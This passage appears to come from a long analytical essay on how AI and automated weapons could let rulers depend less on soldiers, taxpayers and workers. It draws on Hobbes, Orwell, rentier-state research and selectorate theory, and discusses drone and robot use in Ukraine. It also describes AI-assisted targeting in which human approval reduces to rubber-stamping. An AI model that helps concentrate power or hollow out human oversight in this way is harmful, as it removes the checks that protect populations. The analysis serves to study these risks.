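Commanders have good reason to want the first two safeguards, because these protect their control from hackers and faulty machines. They tend to resist the third because it limits what they can do, and it usually needs their agreement. But the third matters most when the danger is the ruler. Yoon's orders were genuine, so a system that only checked who had sent them would have passed them on.

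One answer is to settle the rules before anyone knows who will benefit from breaking them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even powerful leaders should want protection against a coup by somebody else. That might persuade a government that expects to lose an election one day, though probably not a dictator. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, because waiting for a second signature does little harm with a weapon that nobody fires but could lose a battle in a drone war. Torges himself expects competition between armies to push them towards faster and more autonomous systems.

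### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The best figures come from Ukraine and mostly cover deliveries. Ukraine's ground robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions from January to November 2026, rising from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, according to defence ministry data in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast—and 203,000 Missions Prove It*. Farr (2026) reports in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* that supply and evacuation make up about 95% of robot tasks in the units that use robots most.

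The robot replaces the soldier who used to carry the ammunition, but someone still has to operate it from a distance and rescue it if it gets stuck. A news photograph from November shows soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand. The remote operator can therefore still refuse an order, though from a weaker position than a soldier at the scene. He doesn't have to face the people he is ordered to act against, and a supervisor can more easily watch or replace him.

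Robots have begun to attack as well. Russian drones defeated an assault by 28 armed Ukrainian robots and no soldiers, reported in early November (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses are forcing Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally was only 3,213 for the whole war. But the return to troops and armoured vehicles is plausible, and it means that an army that automates a task may need people for it again at short notice.

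Automation has gone further in choosing targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how American forces used Claude to identify targets in Iran through Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir. People still approve strikes, but they may have little chance to think about them, so an army can lose most of the benefit of human judgement before it replaces anyone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who has to approve a thousand recommended targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. By comparison, Petrov had only one alarm to weigh. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) similarly concludes that militaries in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran nominally met the requirement for human oversight, but that excessive trust in the machines, geopolitical pressure and political resistance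 to accountability undermined it.

There is much less evidence on police. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remotely controlled robot, but they improvised with a bomb-disposal machine and made every decision themselves. Much police work also takes more physical skill than driving supplies along a track, such as searching a building or holding a struggling person without killing him. Officers also have to tell a lawmaker from a bystander in a crowd.

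Robots may nevertheless be more useful to a ruler at home than their record in Ukraine suggests. Enemy drones destroy them at the front, but protesters seldom have drones. A robot that would last an hour near Russian lines could patrol a city square for months, and it would need to do little more than frighten people away. It would have been less useful to Yoon, who wanted the members of parliament removed from the building alive.

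## When people are no longer roughly equal in their power to harm

A ruler guarded by machines has less to fear from his guards, but some of his subjects may still want to kill him. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made this kind of danger the starting point of his case for government. He thought people are roughly equal in their power to harm one another, so even the strong have to reach an agreement with the weak. AI could end that equality by protecting a few people from everyone else.

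### Why even the strongest need a state

Hobbes admitted that some people are stronger or cleverer than others. But the weakest can still kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. In chapter 13 he argued from this premise as follows:

1. Because people have similar abilities, they have similar hopes of getting what they want.
2. When two people want something that only one can have, they become enemies.
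3. Each then has reason to distrust the other, and the safest course is to strike first and subdue anyone who might become a threat.
4. Some people also enjoy conquest, so even those who would be content with little must expand their power to survive.
5. Without an authority strong enough to keep everyone in awe, people therefore live in a state of war.

Hobbes used "war" to mean a standing readiness to fight, even when nobody is fighting. In that condition, nobody would farm or build, because they couldn't count on keeping the results. He argued that to escape it, people have to give up their right to do whatever they like, provided others do the same, and a common authority has to hold them to it.

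Rough equality in the power to harm also means that no one person can master everyone else and impose order alone. Even someone who wins many fights could be killed in the next plot. The strongest therefore have a reason to want a common authority too.

Exact equality isn't necessary for this. Kinch Hoekstra, in a chapter of Lloyd's *Hobbes Today* (2013), points out that the argument requires only that nobody has an overwhelming and obvious natural advantage. He imagines a fighter, Alpha, who has a 1 in 10 chance of dying in each fight. With one fight a day, Alpha's chance of surviving a week is:

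0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

The same arithmetic suggests how much protection a person would need for the argument to fail. If each attack has a small probability *p* of killing them, their chance of being killed reaches one half after about 0.69/*p* attacks. With one attack a day, that takes about 19 years if *p* is 1 in 10,000, and about 1,900 years if *p* is 1 in a million. A person with the second level of protection could ignore other people's hostility.

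Hobbes relied on the same vulnerability to explain why people should keep their promises. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he describes a fool who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he benefits, particularly if it would make him strong enough to ignore other people's power. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that allies who understand their own interests will not keep a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive them. A fool with an army of machines could do without allies, so this reply would give him much less reason to keep his word.

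Early critics doubted that the weak could rely on alliances. James Tyrrell, whom Hoekstra quotes, objected in 1692 that the strong can form alliances too, which would widen the gap. He also argued that being able to kill someone does not make you their equal, citing a pope who had choked to death on a fly.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a milder version of the premise in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He listed "approximate equality" among a few plain facts about people that explain why every lasting legal system restrains violence. Nobody is powerful enough to dominate others for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Hart thought a society must offer mutual restraint to some of its members but can deny it to many others, as slave-owning societies did. Until now, a group that dominated others has had to be fairly large, and its members have had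 to treat one another tolerably, but AI could make that group much smaller.

### How AI could end the balance or restore it

Hobbes thought the weak could kill the strong by secret plot or by alliance, and AI could make both harder. A secret plot often depends on someone close to the target. Hoekstra's examples are a footman who poisons the king and a chambermaid who stabs him in his sleep. A ruler with machine servants and guards would have fewer people near him, and the guards would never sleep. Automated surveillance and policing would make it harder to form an alliance against him. A hacker or disloyal engineer could still kill him by stealth.

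AI could also make many more people dangerous. Cheap drones, software that finds weaknesses in computer systems, and expert help for untrained people could let small groups do harm that used to take a state. That would restore Hobbes's premise, but it would not necessarily give ordinary people any influence. A threat helps in bargaining only if whoever makes it can also promise to stop, and scattered hackers cannot make promises for one another.

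Both changes could happen at once. If only the ruler can afford good defences, cheap weapons will make his subjects more dangerous to each other but hardly more dangerous to him. Hobbes's premise would then hold among the subjects, but not between them and the ruler. They would need his protection more, and he would need their cooperation less. Under Emerson's rule, both of these shifts in dependence would increase his power over them.

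The weak also need to be clever enough to outwit the strong. The American computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* (2011), argued that people have so far had roughly the same intelligence, as shown by English speakers' ability to learn French. With AI and human enhancement, people could buy more intelligence, either for themselves or in machines that serve them. If intelligence brings wealth, and wealth buys more intelligence, the gap will keep growing. The most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn, which would shut most people out of decisions about their society.

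Hibbard's argument depends on better AI continuing to earn its owner a higher return. Suppose one person starts with ten times another's wealth. If both earn 5% a year, the ratio stays at ten. If better AI lets the richer person earn 10% while the other still earns 5%, the ratio passes 100 after 50 years. Competition could prevent this if it made nearly equal AI cheap for everyone. Hibbard expected voters to support designs that stop AI from taking control of all humans, but he thought politics would probably favour combining AI with people who were already rich and powerful.

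### Muskets, bombs and drones

Other writers have used the power to harm to explain why whole societies become free or despotic. George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), suggested that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, while ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. People could make a flintlock musket almost anywhere, which he thought had made the success of the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could get hold of it and fight for their independence. He thought every development in weapons since then had favoured the state.

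Orwell expected the atomic bomb to continue this trend, since only three or four countries could make one. He thought they would probably agree not to use it against each other, and their subjects might lose all power to revolt. Hobbes had described kings as gladiators who keep their weapons pointed at one another. Rulers in that position have a reason to make terms among themselves, but the terms need not benefit anyone else. If the bomb had been as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle, Orwell thought it might have ended the centralised police state or brought back barbarism.

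AI has features of both of Orwell's classes. Training the most capable models takes a huge industrial effort, but copying a finished model is cheap. Many people can afford one small drone, but few can afford ten thousand and the computers to direct them. By Orwell's rule, whether AI favours the state therefore depends on whether single drones or large coordinated fleets decide most fights.

The 2026 online forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that armoured horsemen favoured autocracies, which could supply them more easily, and that firearms then made large numbers of people matter again. Unlike Orwell, it holds that even expensive weapons such as tanks and bombers left rulers dependent on popular support, because only states that their people widely believe in can afford enough modern weapons to fight another great power.

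The essay suggests that automation could end this dependence. States might be able to produce weapons without popular support. Empires sometimes recruited police from a different ethnic group, hoping that resentment would make them brutal, and autonomous weapons could let governments use similar brutality on a much larger scale. Governments might then easily ignore mass protests, though individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems.

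One reader of the essay asked why democracy had not arrived by about 1500, when longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights. This is a serious problem for Orwell's rule too, because medieval England had the longbow but did not become a democracy. Orwell said only that cheap weapons give people a chance, which they may fail to take for centuries. But if so, weapons explain only a small part of why democracy arrived when it did.

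Another reader argued that easily replaced peasants had never gained much from fighting, and that freedom came when armies relied on a trained class that was large enough to need a vote and had the money and education to organise. Athens relied on its heavy infantry, who were also voters. Someone else added the skilled rowers of its warships, who were generally middle or lower class. If wars come to depend on large numbers of young engineers who fly drones, those engineers could demand a share of power, but hardly anyone could if wars depend on a few executives who own powerful AI. This is plausible, but even if armies need a few hundred thousand drone pilots, the pilots might win privileges for themselves without doing much for everyone else.

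The longest argument was about what happens after a victory. One critic said that neither a conqueror nor a ruler facing revolt at home can draw much from a modern economy unless people accept the government. He argued that no number of robots could secure even a mine in a truly hostile region unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel the population. A defender of the essay replied that a ruler might want only the mine, which machines could run. Someone else pointed out that the two largely agreed, and that the open question was how willing rulers would be to kill or expel people.

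The critic is right about any economy that still needs willing workers. Where machines do the work, people's hostility does a ruler less harm, and their safety depends more on whether he or those carrying out his orders would refuse to massacre them. If obedient robots carried out his orders, people's safety would depend on his conscience alone.

### Equality as a condition of peace

If human equality is only a fact about people's power to harm, AI could end it. But Hobbes also gave a reason for treating people as equals whether or not they are. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he said that people should acknowledge their equality if nature has made them equal, and should accept equality even if it has not, because people who think themselves equal will not make peace on any other terms. He called the refusal to accept others as equals pride.

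Hoekstra thinks this second reason is more important. Hobbes himself acknowledges large natural differences in strength, experience, reason and passion, so he may not have believed that people have equal abilities. On Hoekstra's reading, Hobbes says that people are equal because they ought to treat each other as equals. This is somewhat like telling a stranger that it is nice to meet them, which helps even if neither person knows whether it is true. The philosopher Mathias Risse (2020) discusses this reading in a paper in *Dangerous Science* on whether genetics or AI might undermine ideas about equality. If Hobbes was not describing people's abilities, a new difference in ability does not refute him.

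A large enough difference in power would still remove Hobbes's reason for accepting equality. He thought people should not show contempt for others because most would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. A ruler whom they cannot hurt has no reason to fear their anger. AI would have to protect the ruler more completely than on the first reading, because people who cannot kill him may still be able to disturb the peace. If AI did protect him that well, Hobbes would offer those people little help. Hoekstra notes that in two earlier books Hobbes argued that irresistible power gives someone a right to rule those who cannot resist.

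In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humans should treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own no property. Hume added that Europeans' great superiority had tempted them to see American Indians in this way, and to abandon even humane treatment. He thought that men together were strong enough to keep women in slavery, but that women could usually charm or persuade some men into abandoning the others. If the stronger side relied on obedient machines instead of people, the weaker side could not win them over in this way.

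If equal standing rested only on equal danger, a ruler whom AI protected from his subjects would owe them no more than Hume thought we would owe creatures too weak to resist us. They could hope for kindness, but they could not call it unjust if he took their homes. This is hard to accept because we do not believe it of people who are already defenceless. A newborn baby cannot threaten anyone, but stealing the baby's inheritance is still unjust. Equal danger explains why powerful people often behave justly better than it explains why they should.

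Guido Frilli (2025), in *Hobbes on Equality and Recognition*, finds a firmer moral basis for equality in Hobbes himself. He argues that people who make agreements must recognise each other as persons of equal worth who want to govern themselves, so Hobbesian equality is more than a useful claim for keeping the peace. That recognition could still matter when one side has become much stronger. Frilli concedes that it fits awkwardly with the rest of Hobbes's politics, because subjects who insist on their equal worth may threaten the sovereign.

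People can still have a moral reason to treat each other as equals when they are no longer equally dangerous to each other, but they have to act on it. The political scientist Joshua Dienstag, in *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality*, compares equality to friendship, which exists only as long as people keep taking part in it. He worries that genetically modified people might decide they are superior and withdraw from political life with everyone else. People whom AI protects from the rest of society could withdraw in the same way.

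## Taxes, workers, soldiers and the value of a population

Even a ruler whose subjects cannot hurt him may want them healthy and at work, because he lives off what they produce. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on the rise of democracy and finds that rulers who wanted to keep their power often gave some of it away because they needed something in return. They gave taxpayers a say in government, soldiers the vote and workers an education. AI could supply much of what rulers gained from these exchanges. How much people would then lose depends on whether the exchanges explain their rights, and the evidence that they do is uneven.

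### A say in return for taxes

A ruler can seize a merchant's silver once, but to collect taxes every year he has to find out what people own and keep them from hiding it, moving it abroad or producing less. Collecting taxes costs less when people agree to pay, so rulers have often let taxpayers help decide how much to raise and how to spend it. Political scientists call this *fiscal bargaining*. Rulers often had to bargain to fund wars, which cost more than their own lands could bring in.

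*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found some statistical evidence that states raised larger armies if they had assemblies that could refuse taxes or control spending. This fits the theory, since people who can monitor a ruler's spending should be more willing to pay taxes and lend him money.

But many rulers have taxed without consent. French kings did not call the Estates-General, the assembly that traditionally approved new taxes, between 1614 and 1789, and Russian tsars taxed serfs who had no say. In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), the American political scientist Michael Ross tested whether taxation leads to democracy, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people got for them,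 but not when governments took a larger share of income. A government with another source of money could therefore avoid demands for representation by keeping taxes low.

Bargaining over taxes also explains the rights of the rich better than those of the poor. Early assemblies mostly represented landowners, clergy and merchants, and most Europeans paid taxes for centuries before they could vote.

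### The vote in return for military service

A state can tax people and hire soldiers with the money, or it can conscript citizens for little pay. Conscription is in effect a tax collected as labour, and some conscripts die. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, describe a bargain that might follow, in which men are more willing to accept conscription if they also have the vote.

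Rulers had little reason to offer this while armies were small. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would otherwise have eaten everything nearby and starved. Trains could carry enough food for millions of men at the front, and France first used them on a large scale in its Italian campaign of 1859.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage measured the effect and found that in wars after 1859, the great powers' armies were on average about two million larger than before. The share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. It fell by about the same amount after 1970, when cruise missiles and other guided weapons let states strike precisely from far away. Onorato and colleagues found no general jump after 1789, although many historians credit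 mass armies to the French Revolution and its idea of a nation in arms.

The length of a country's railways accounts for much of the rise. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, and once track is included, the jump in 1859 shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. However, the estimates changed when both world wars were left out, and there have been few great-power wars since 1970 from which to judge the decline. Still, the study suggests that rulers needed mass armies for only about a century, and that weapons had begun to end this need long before AI.

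Conscription also reached the better-off late. Under Napoleon, a Frenchman with money could pay a substitute, and France did not make service fully universal until 1905. Russia did so in 1874, Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917.

Ingesson and colleagues studied whether military service brought the vote in countries where some men still lacked it. Their data cover 1,371 country-years since the Napoleonic Wars, in which governments extended male suffrage to more social classes 47 times. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only during a war.

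The timing matters because conscripts might instead have won the vote by frightening their rulers. If so, the effect should be strongest just after a war, when the troops are home but still armed. Conscription should also go with other democratic reforms, such as ending a monarch's control over the choice of government. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and wider democratisation. In their results, the vote looks more like a reward for sacrifice, although they had only 47 cases.

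States did not consistently tie political rights to military service. China has conscripted soldiers since 1953 without holding competitive national elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 although they did not serve in the army.

The decline of conscription is more encouraging. According to *Explaining the worldwide decline in the length of mandatory military service, 1970–2010*, compulsory service has declined considerably since 1970. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone, so people can evidently keep a right after the state stops needing the service that helped them win it.

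Other concessions may be less secure. Scheve and Stasavage, cited by Ingesson and colleagues, argue that governments raised taxes on the rich in the twentieth century to compensate those who had fought in the world wars. The top rate of American income tax fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. The fall had many causes, but one would expect it if rulers first cut the benefits that are easiest to withdraw. Britain and the United States still needed their people as workers and taxpayers after they ended the draft, and no democracy has yet stopped needing people as soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once.

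### Schooling in return for productive work

Industrial employers in Britain and the United States came to need workers who could read, count and follow written instructions, which gave governments a reason to pay for schools. Von Knebel points out that the benefits took decades to arrive and were spread across the whole economy, so an individual factory owner gained little from educating a child who might work for someone else. A government is better placed to gain because it can tax the child's later income wherever he works.

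AI could change this. Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a pupil's education, which raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by $40,000 in today's money. With a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $12,000, which is $2,000 more than it spent. If AI halves the increase in earnings to $20,000, the government gets back only $6,000. The education is still worth more than it costs, but a ruler who cares only about revenue would stop paying for it. Rulers could therefore lose this reason to educate people while most people still had jobs.

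People might also lose interest in learning. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho imagines a student who reads that an AI system now beats 85% of human programmers and decides not to learn programming. If many students do this, the next group of programmers will be less skilled and employers will have more reason to use AI, which will discourage later students. Carvalho thinks this could make people economically useless sooner than progress in AI alone would.

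Employers' need for skills only partly explains why states built schools. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that states often built primary schools to make children obedient, particularly after rebellions alarmed their rulers. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763, well before it industrialised. A ruler with this motive might keep schools open even after AI had taken the jobs, but might not let them teach pupils to think for themselves.

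### What oil did to the bargain

Rentier states live mainly on rents, which are income from owning something scarce, such as oil, beyond what it costs to produce. They offer the closest existing example of rulers who do not need their people's taxes. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries whose economies relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and gave three possible reasons. Governments with oil income may keep taxes low and spend freely, which weakens demands for a say in government. They may also pay for larger security forces. And their people may grow richer without moving into the educated, specialised jobs that elsewhere make it easier to organise.

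Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing oil states with other countries proves little, they argued, because the oil states may have been undemocratic for older reasons. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and generally did not find that a country became less democratic as its income from resources grew.

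Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the whole period obscures a change in who got the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or took a larger share, and from that time oil did make transitions to democracy less likely. The reply is convincing, since oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler receives the income. But it narrows the original claim, because there is more evidence that oil helps existing dictators survive than that it destroys democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has remained one.

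Even among dictatorships, oil money has had very different results. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in some oil states to rulers' fear of revolt, so a ruler who does not need people's taxes can still have other reasons to keep them content.

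### Income from AI

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect a state funded by AI profits to invest less in its people. They call this the *intelligence curse* and think it will be stronger than the effect of oil. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and they have a reason to train workers for when the oil runs out. AI might do that work instead of people, and it will not run out.

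Most governments are a long way from this. Taxes on company profits made up only 11.5% of tax revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Taxes on people's wages and spending brought in far more.

Carvalho describes how the change might come about, in a scenario he presents as an extreme risk, not a forecast. In it, AI displaces workers, and governments lose income tax just as more people need welfare payments. Governments then have to get the money from AI companies, which can ask for influence over how the state spends it. The companies could also threaten to cut off a government or a rival firm that depends on their systems.

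AI income differs from oil income because private firms own the leading AI systems, whereas in most oil states the government owns the oil. A ruler who lives on taxes from AI firms still bargains over taxes, but with a few companies instead of millions of taxpayers. If rulers still grant representation in exchange for taxes, the companies will get it. A ruler could avoid this bargaining by nationalising the companies, as oil states did with their oil industries in the 1970s, and would then be much closer to the ruler of a rentier state.

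AI profits are also easier to move than oil. Carvalho explains that an AI company could put its intellectual property in a tax haven and have its branches elsewhere pay to use it, so that little profit appears in countries with high taxes. Most governments outside the United States would then lose tax revenue from workers without gaining much from AI. They would be poorer than oil states and might need their remaining taxpayers more than before. Data centres and power stations are harder to move, so a government that has them could tax those instead.

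Von Knebel draws on the political scientist Carles Boix, who argues that rich people fear democracy less when they can move their capital abroad, because voters then cannot tax them heavily. Land and oil cannot move, so their owners have more to lose from elections. Von Knebel worries that AI wealth will resemble oil in this respect, since a few people may control the computing hardware and data. If AI profits can move easily, Boix's argument suggests that their owners would tolerate elections, but voters would get little of the money.

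Carvalho also imagines wealthy families who stop using markets. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and the things it buys. If it converts the factory to make robots, and the robots grow its food and clean its house, there are no sales or wages left to tax. A government could still tax the land and the factory, and would have good reason to. The family would be fully independent only if it could also defend its property without the state's help.

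### Would the owners of AI need customers?

Oil states can sell to foreigners, but if AI replaces workers everywhere, companies may run out of people who can afford their products. The owners of AI might then want governments to give people money. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines this with a mathematical model in which the owners of modern industry hold all political power.

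In the model, everyone buys goods in the same order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. AI replaces all skilled workers, so everyone earns the same basic wage. Producers of necessities still sell to everyone and save the cost of skilled staff, while producers of luxuries lose their customers.

Suppose each worker earns $100, and each good sells for $10 and costs $5 to make. Workers can buy the ten most basic goods, and the producers earn a total profit of $50 per worker. The producer of the twelfth good sells nothing. He would like the government to tax profits at one third and divide the money equally, which would give each worker another $20, enough to buy twelve goods. But the producers as a group would pay $20 per worker in tax and gain only $10 in extra profit, so their total profit would fall to $40 per worker.

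The outcome depends on how the owners settle their disagreement. If a luxury producer decides, he chooses a basic income just high enough for people to buy his product. If the state cannot collect that much tax, he may prefer to restrict AI and keep the skilled middle class employed. If politicians instead favor whoever pays them most, producers of necessities outbid the rest and redistribution falls to zero. They would even pay to block AI if they expected it to bring high taxes they could not prevent.

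The need for customers is therefore a weak protection. It gives some owners a reason to support a basic income, but owners as a group lose money when they pay people to buy their goods. The model also assumes that people keep their basic wage. If robots eliminated that wage too, workers would have nothing to spend, and even the producers of necessities would lose their market. Those producers might then support redistribution or, like Carvalho's families, use their machines to make things for themselves and one another.

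### What people add to a state's power

Rulers also compete with other rulers, and a state that neglects its people may fall behind one that does not. Von Knebel argues that this competition helped democracy survive. He cites a study by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that countries' income per head rose by about 20% after they became democratic. Democracies have also won an unusually large share of their wars, partly because they choose them more carefully. He expects AI to erode these advantages, since automated weapons do not need motivated soldiers and AI could invent things equally well for a dictator. His case is suggestive at best, because he relies on other people's research and acknowledges that its findings are mixed on whether democracies are more innovative even now.

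How much a population adds to a state's power depends partly on how one measures power. The American political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that measures such as total GDP exaggerate the strength of large, poor countries, because they ignore what it costs to feed, police and serve a population. Nineteenth-century China had one of the world's largest economies but lost wars to Britain and Japan. Beckley proposed a simple index, which he found picked the winners of past wars and disputes better than the usual measures:

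power = GDP × GDP per head

Suppose country A has 1 billion people and a GDP of $20 trillion, while country B has 100 million people and a GDP of $10 trillion. B has half of A's output but scores 2.5 times as high, because its output per head is five times as large. What AI does to this lead depends on how the new output is shared between the two countries:

| | A: GDP and GDP per head | B: GDP and GDP per head | B's score divided by A's |
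|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20 trillion; $20,000 | $10 trillion; $100,000 | 2.5 |
| AI adds $10 trillion to each country | $30 trillion; $30,000 | $20 trillion; $200,000 | 4.4 |
| AI adds $10,000 per person in each country | $30 trillion; $30,000 | $11 trillion; $110,000 | 1.3 |

If output from AI depends on data centres, and both countries build the same number, B's lead grows. If output depends on how many people use AI in their work, A nearly catches up. Carvalho expects something like the first case, in which production, invention and military strength no longer depend on the size of a country's population.

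Beckley's index equals GDP squared divided by population, so if a country's population falls by 20% and machines keep its GDP steady, its score rises by 25%. When people did nearly all the work, a loss of that size would have reduced GDP too. If machines do the work, people who produce nothing only lower the score, so the index gives a ruler no reason to value them. This does not prove that a ruler would gain by having fewer subjects, since Beckley tested the index on wars that people fought and economies that people ran.

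Many countries will have fewer workers whatever their rulers do, because birth rates have fallen. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries whose workforces were ageing faster adopted more industrial robots. In such countries a robot may fill a job that nobody is available to do, so it need not put anyone out of work, but it could still reduce workers' leverage. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, labourers in England could demand higher pay because landlords had nobody to replace them. By Emerson's rule, workers would have less power to make such demands if robots could replace them.

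Competition between states pushes rulers to invest in whatever adds most to their strength, so they will choose schools over data centres only if an extra dollar spent on schools adds more. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the best reason to think it might. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain more from using a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, throughout the economy than from inventing it first or dominating the industry that makes it. Wide use requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular businesses.

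In one of Ding's examples, Germany led in scientific chemistry around 1900 and its chemical firms dominated their market, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread new machine tools across many industries, and became the stronger economy. In another, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips in the late twentieth century, but the United States had far more people trained in software and used computers more widely. If AI follows this pattern, a ruler who educates only a small elite will fall behind one who educates many people.

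The pattern may not last, because AI agents may be able to work out how a business should use AI and then make the changes, whereas Ding's other technologies, such as the electric motor, could not redesign a factory. The more of this work agents can do, the fewer engineers a country needs. Von Knebel notes that governments and companies now compete fiercely for AI specialists, and that Chinese firms have recruited chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. But these specialists are few, and a ruler can train or poach them without educating everyone else.

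Competition would therefore protect people longest in countries where poverty or export controls on chips keep the state from getting enough AI to replace them. Rulers would have less need to invest in their people the more AI they had.

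## How many supporters a ruler needs

Even a ruler who has stopped investing in most of his people has to keep some of them loyal, or a rival will replace him. Selectorate theory is an attempt to work out how many supporters he needs, how much their loyalty costs, and what everyone else gets. The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). If AI reduced the number of supporters a ruler needs, then according to the theory, whether loyalty would cost him less depends largely on how easily he could replace the supporters who are left.

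The *selectorate*, S, is everyone with a formal or practical part in choosing the ruler. The *winning coalition*, W, consists of the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a presidential democracy, the selectorate is the voters, and the winning coalition is about half of them. A prime minister may need only a quarter of the votes, if she needs half the seats in parliament and each seat takes half the votes in its district. In a one-party state, the winning coalition may be a few dozen generals, ministers and security chiefs.

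The ruler can spend his revenue, R, on public goods and private goods. Public goods, such as national defence and the rule of law, benefit everyone, while private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and well-paid posts, go only to supporters. The ruler keeps whatever he doesn't spend.

Most people who work for a ruler are not in the winning coalition. A general belongs to it because thousands of soldiers follow him, but no individual soldier belongs to it. If the ruler can command drones directly, he no longer needs the general or the soldiers. But replacing a thousand clerks with AI may not shrink the coalition if nobody could have used those clerks to bring the ruler down.

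### What a defector gives up

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe a contest that repeats in every period:

1. The ruler picks W supporters and decides what to give them.
2. A challenger picks his own coalition, including at least one of the ruler's supporters, and makes a rival offer.
3. Members of the selectorate choose between the two. The challenger wins only if he leaves the ruler with fewer than W supporters and gathers at least W of his own.

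The challenger can offer all the revenue to the people who put him in power, but he can't commit to keeping them afterwards. Everyone in the selectorate gets on better with some leaders than with others, for reasons such as friendship or ideology. A new ruler finds out who his natural allies are only once he is in office. He then keeps the W people closest to him and drops the rest, so a defector has only about a W/S chance of a lasting place. The present ruler has already found his allies, so his supporters can expect to keep their places.

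The condition for loyalty is simplest if the ruler provides only private goods. Suppose he spends *m* a year in total, which his W supporters share equally, and people value a payment next year at δ times the same payment now. A supporter stays loyal if:

(m/W) / (1 − δ) ≥ R/W + [δ / (1 − δ)] × (W/S) × (m/W)

The left side is the value of keeping his present share for good. The right side is the challenger's single large payment, plus a W/S chance of an ordinary share in every later year. The least the ruler can spend is therefore:

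m = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

This version applies when W is no more than about half of S. Oddly, it implies that a ruler can spend less on patient supporters. The ruler's advantage over a challenger lies in the future, so it matters more to people who care about the future.

Public goods weaken loyalty because a supporter who loses his place in the ruling coalition still benefits from them. A ruler who relies on public goods has less to threaten his supporters with and must spend more to keep their support.

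### Public goods, theft and time in office

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use an example to show how the number of supporters a ruler needs affects everyone else. A ruler has $1,000, enough to pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 100 supporters, she can give each only $10 in private goods, so they would prefer the public good. If she needs 10, she can give each $100, so they would prefer the private goods. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to them. If AI reduced the number she needs from 100 to 10, everyone else would lose a benefit worth $20, even if nothing else had changed.

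The ruler can keep R − m, so theft should be greatest where W is small and S is large. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that rulers would most like universal suffrage with rigged elections, because almost anyone might then join the coalition but very few people are necessary to it.

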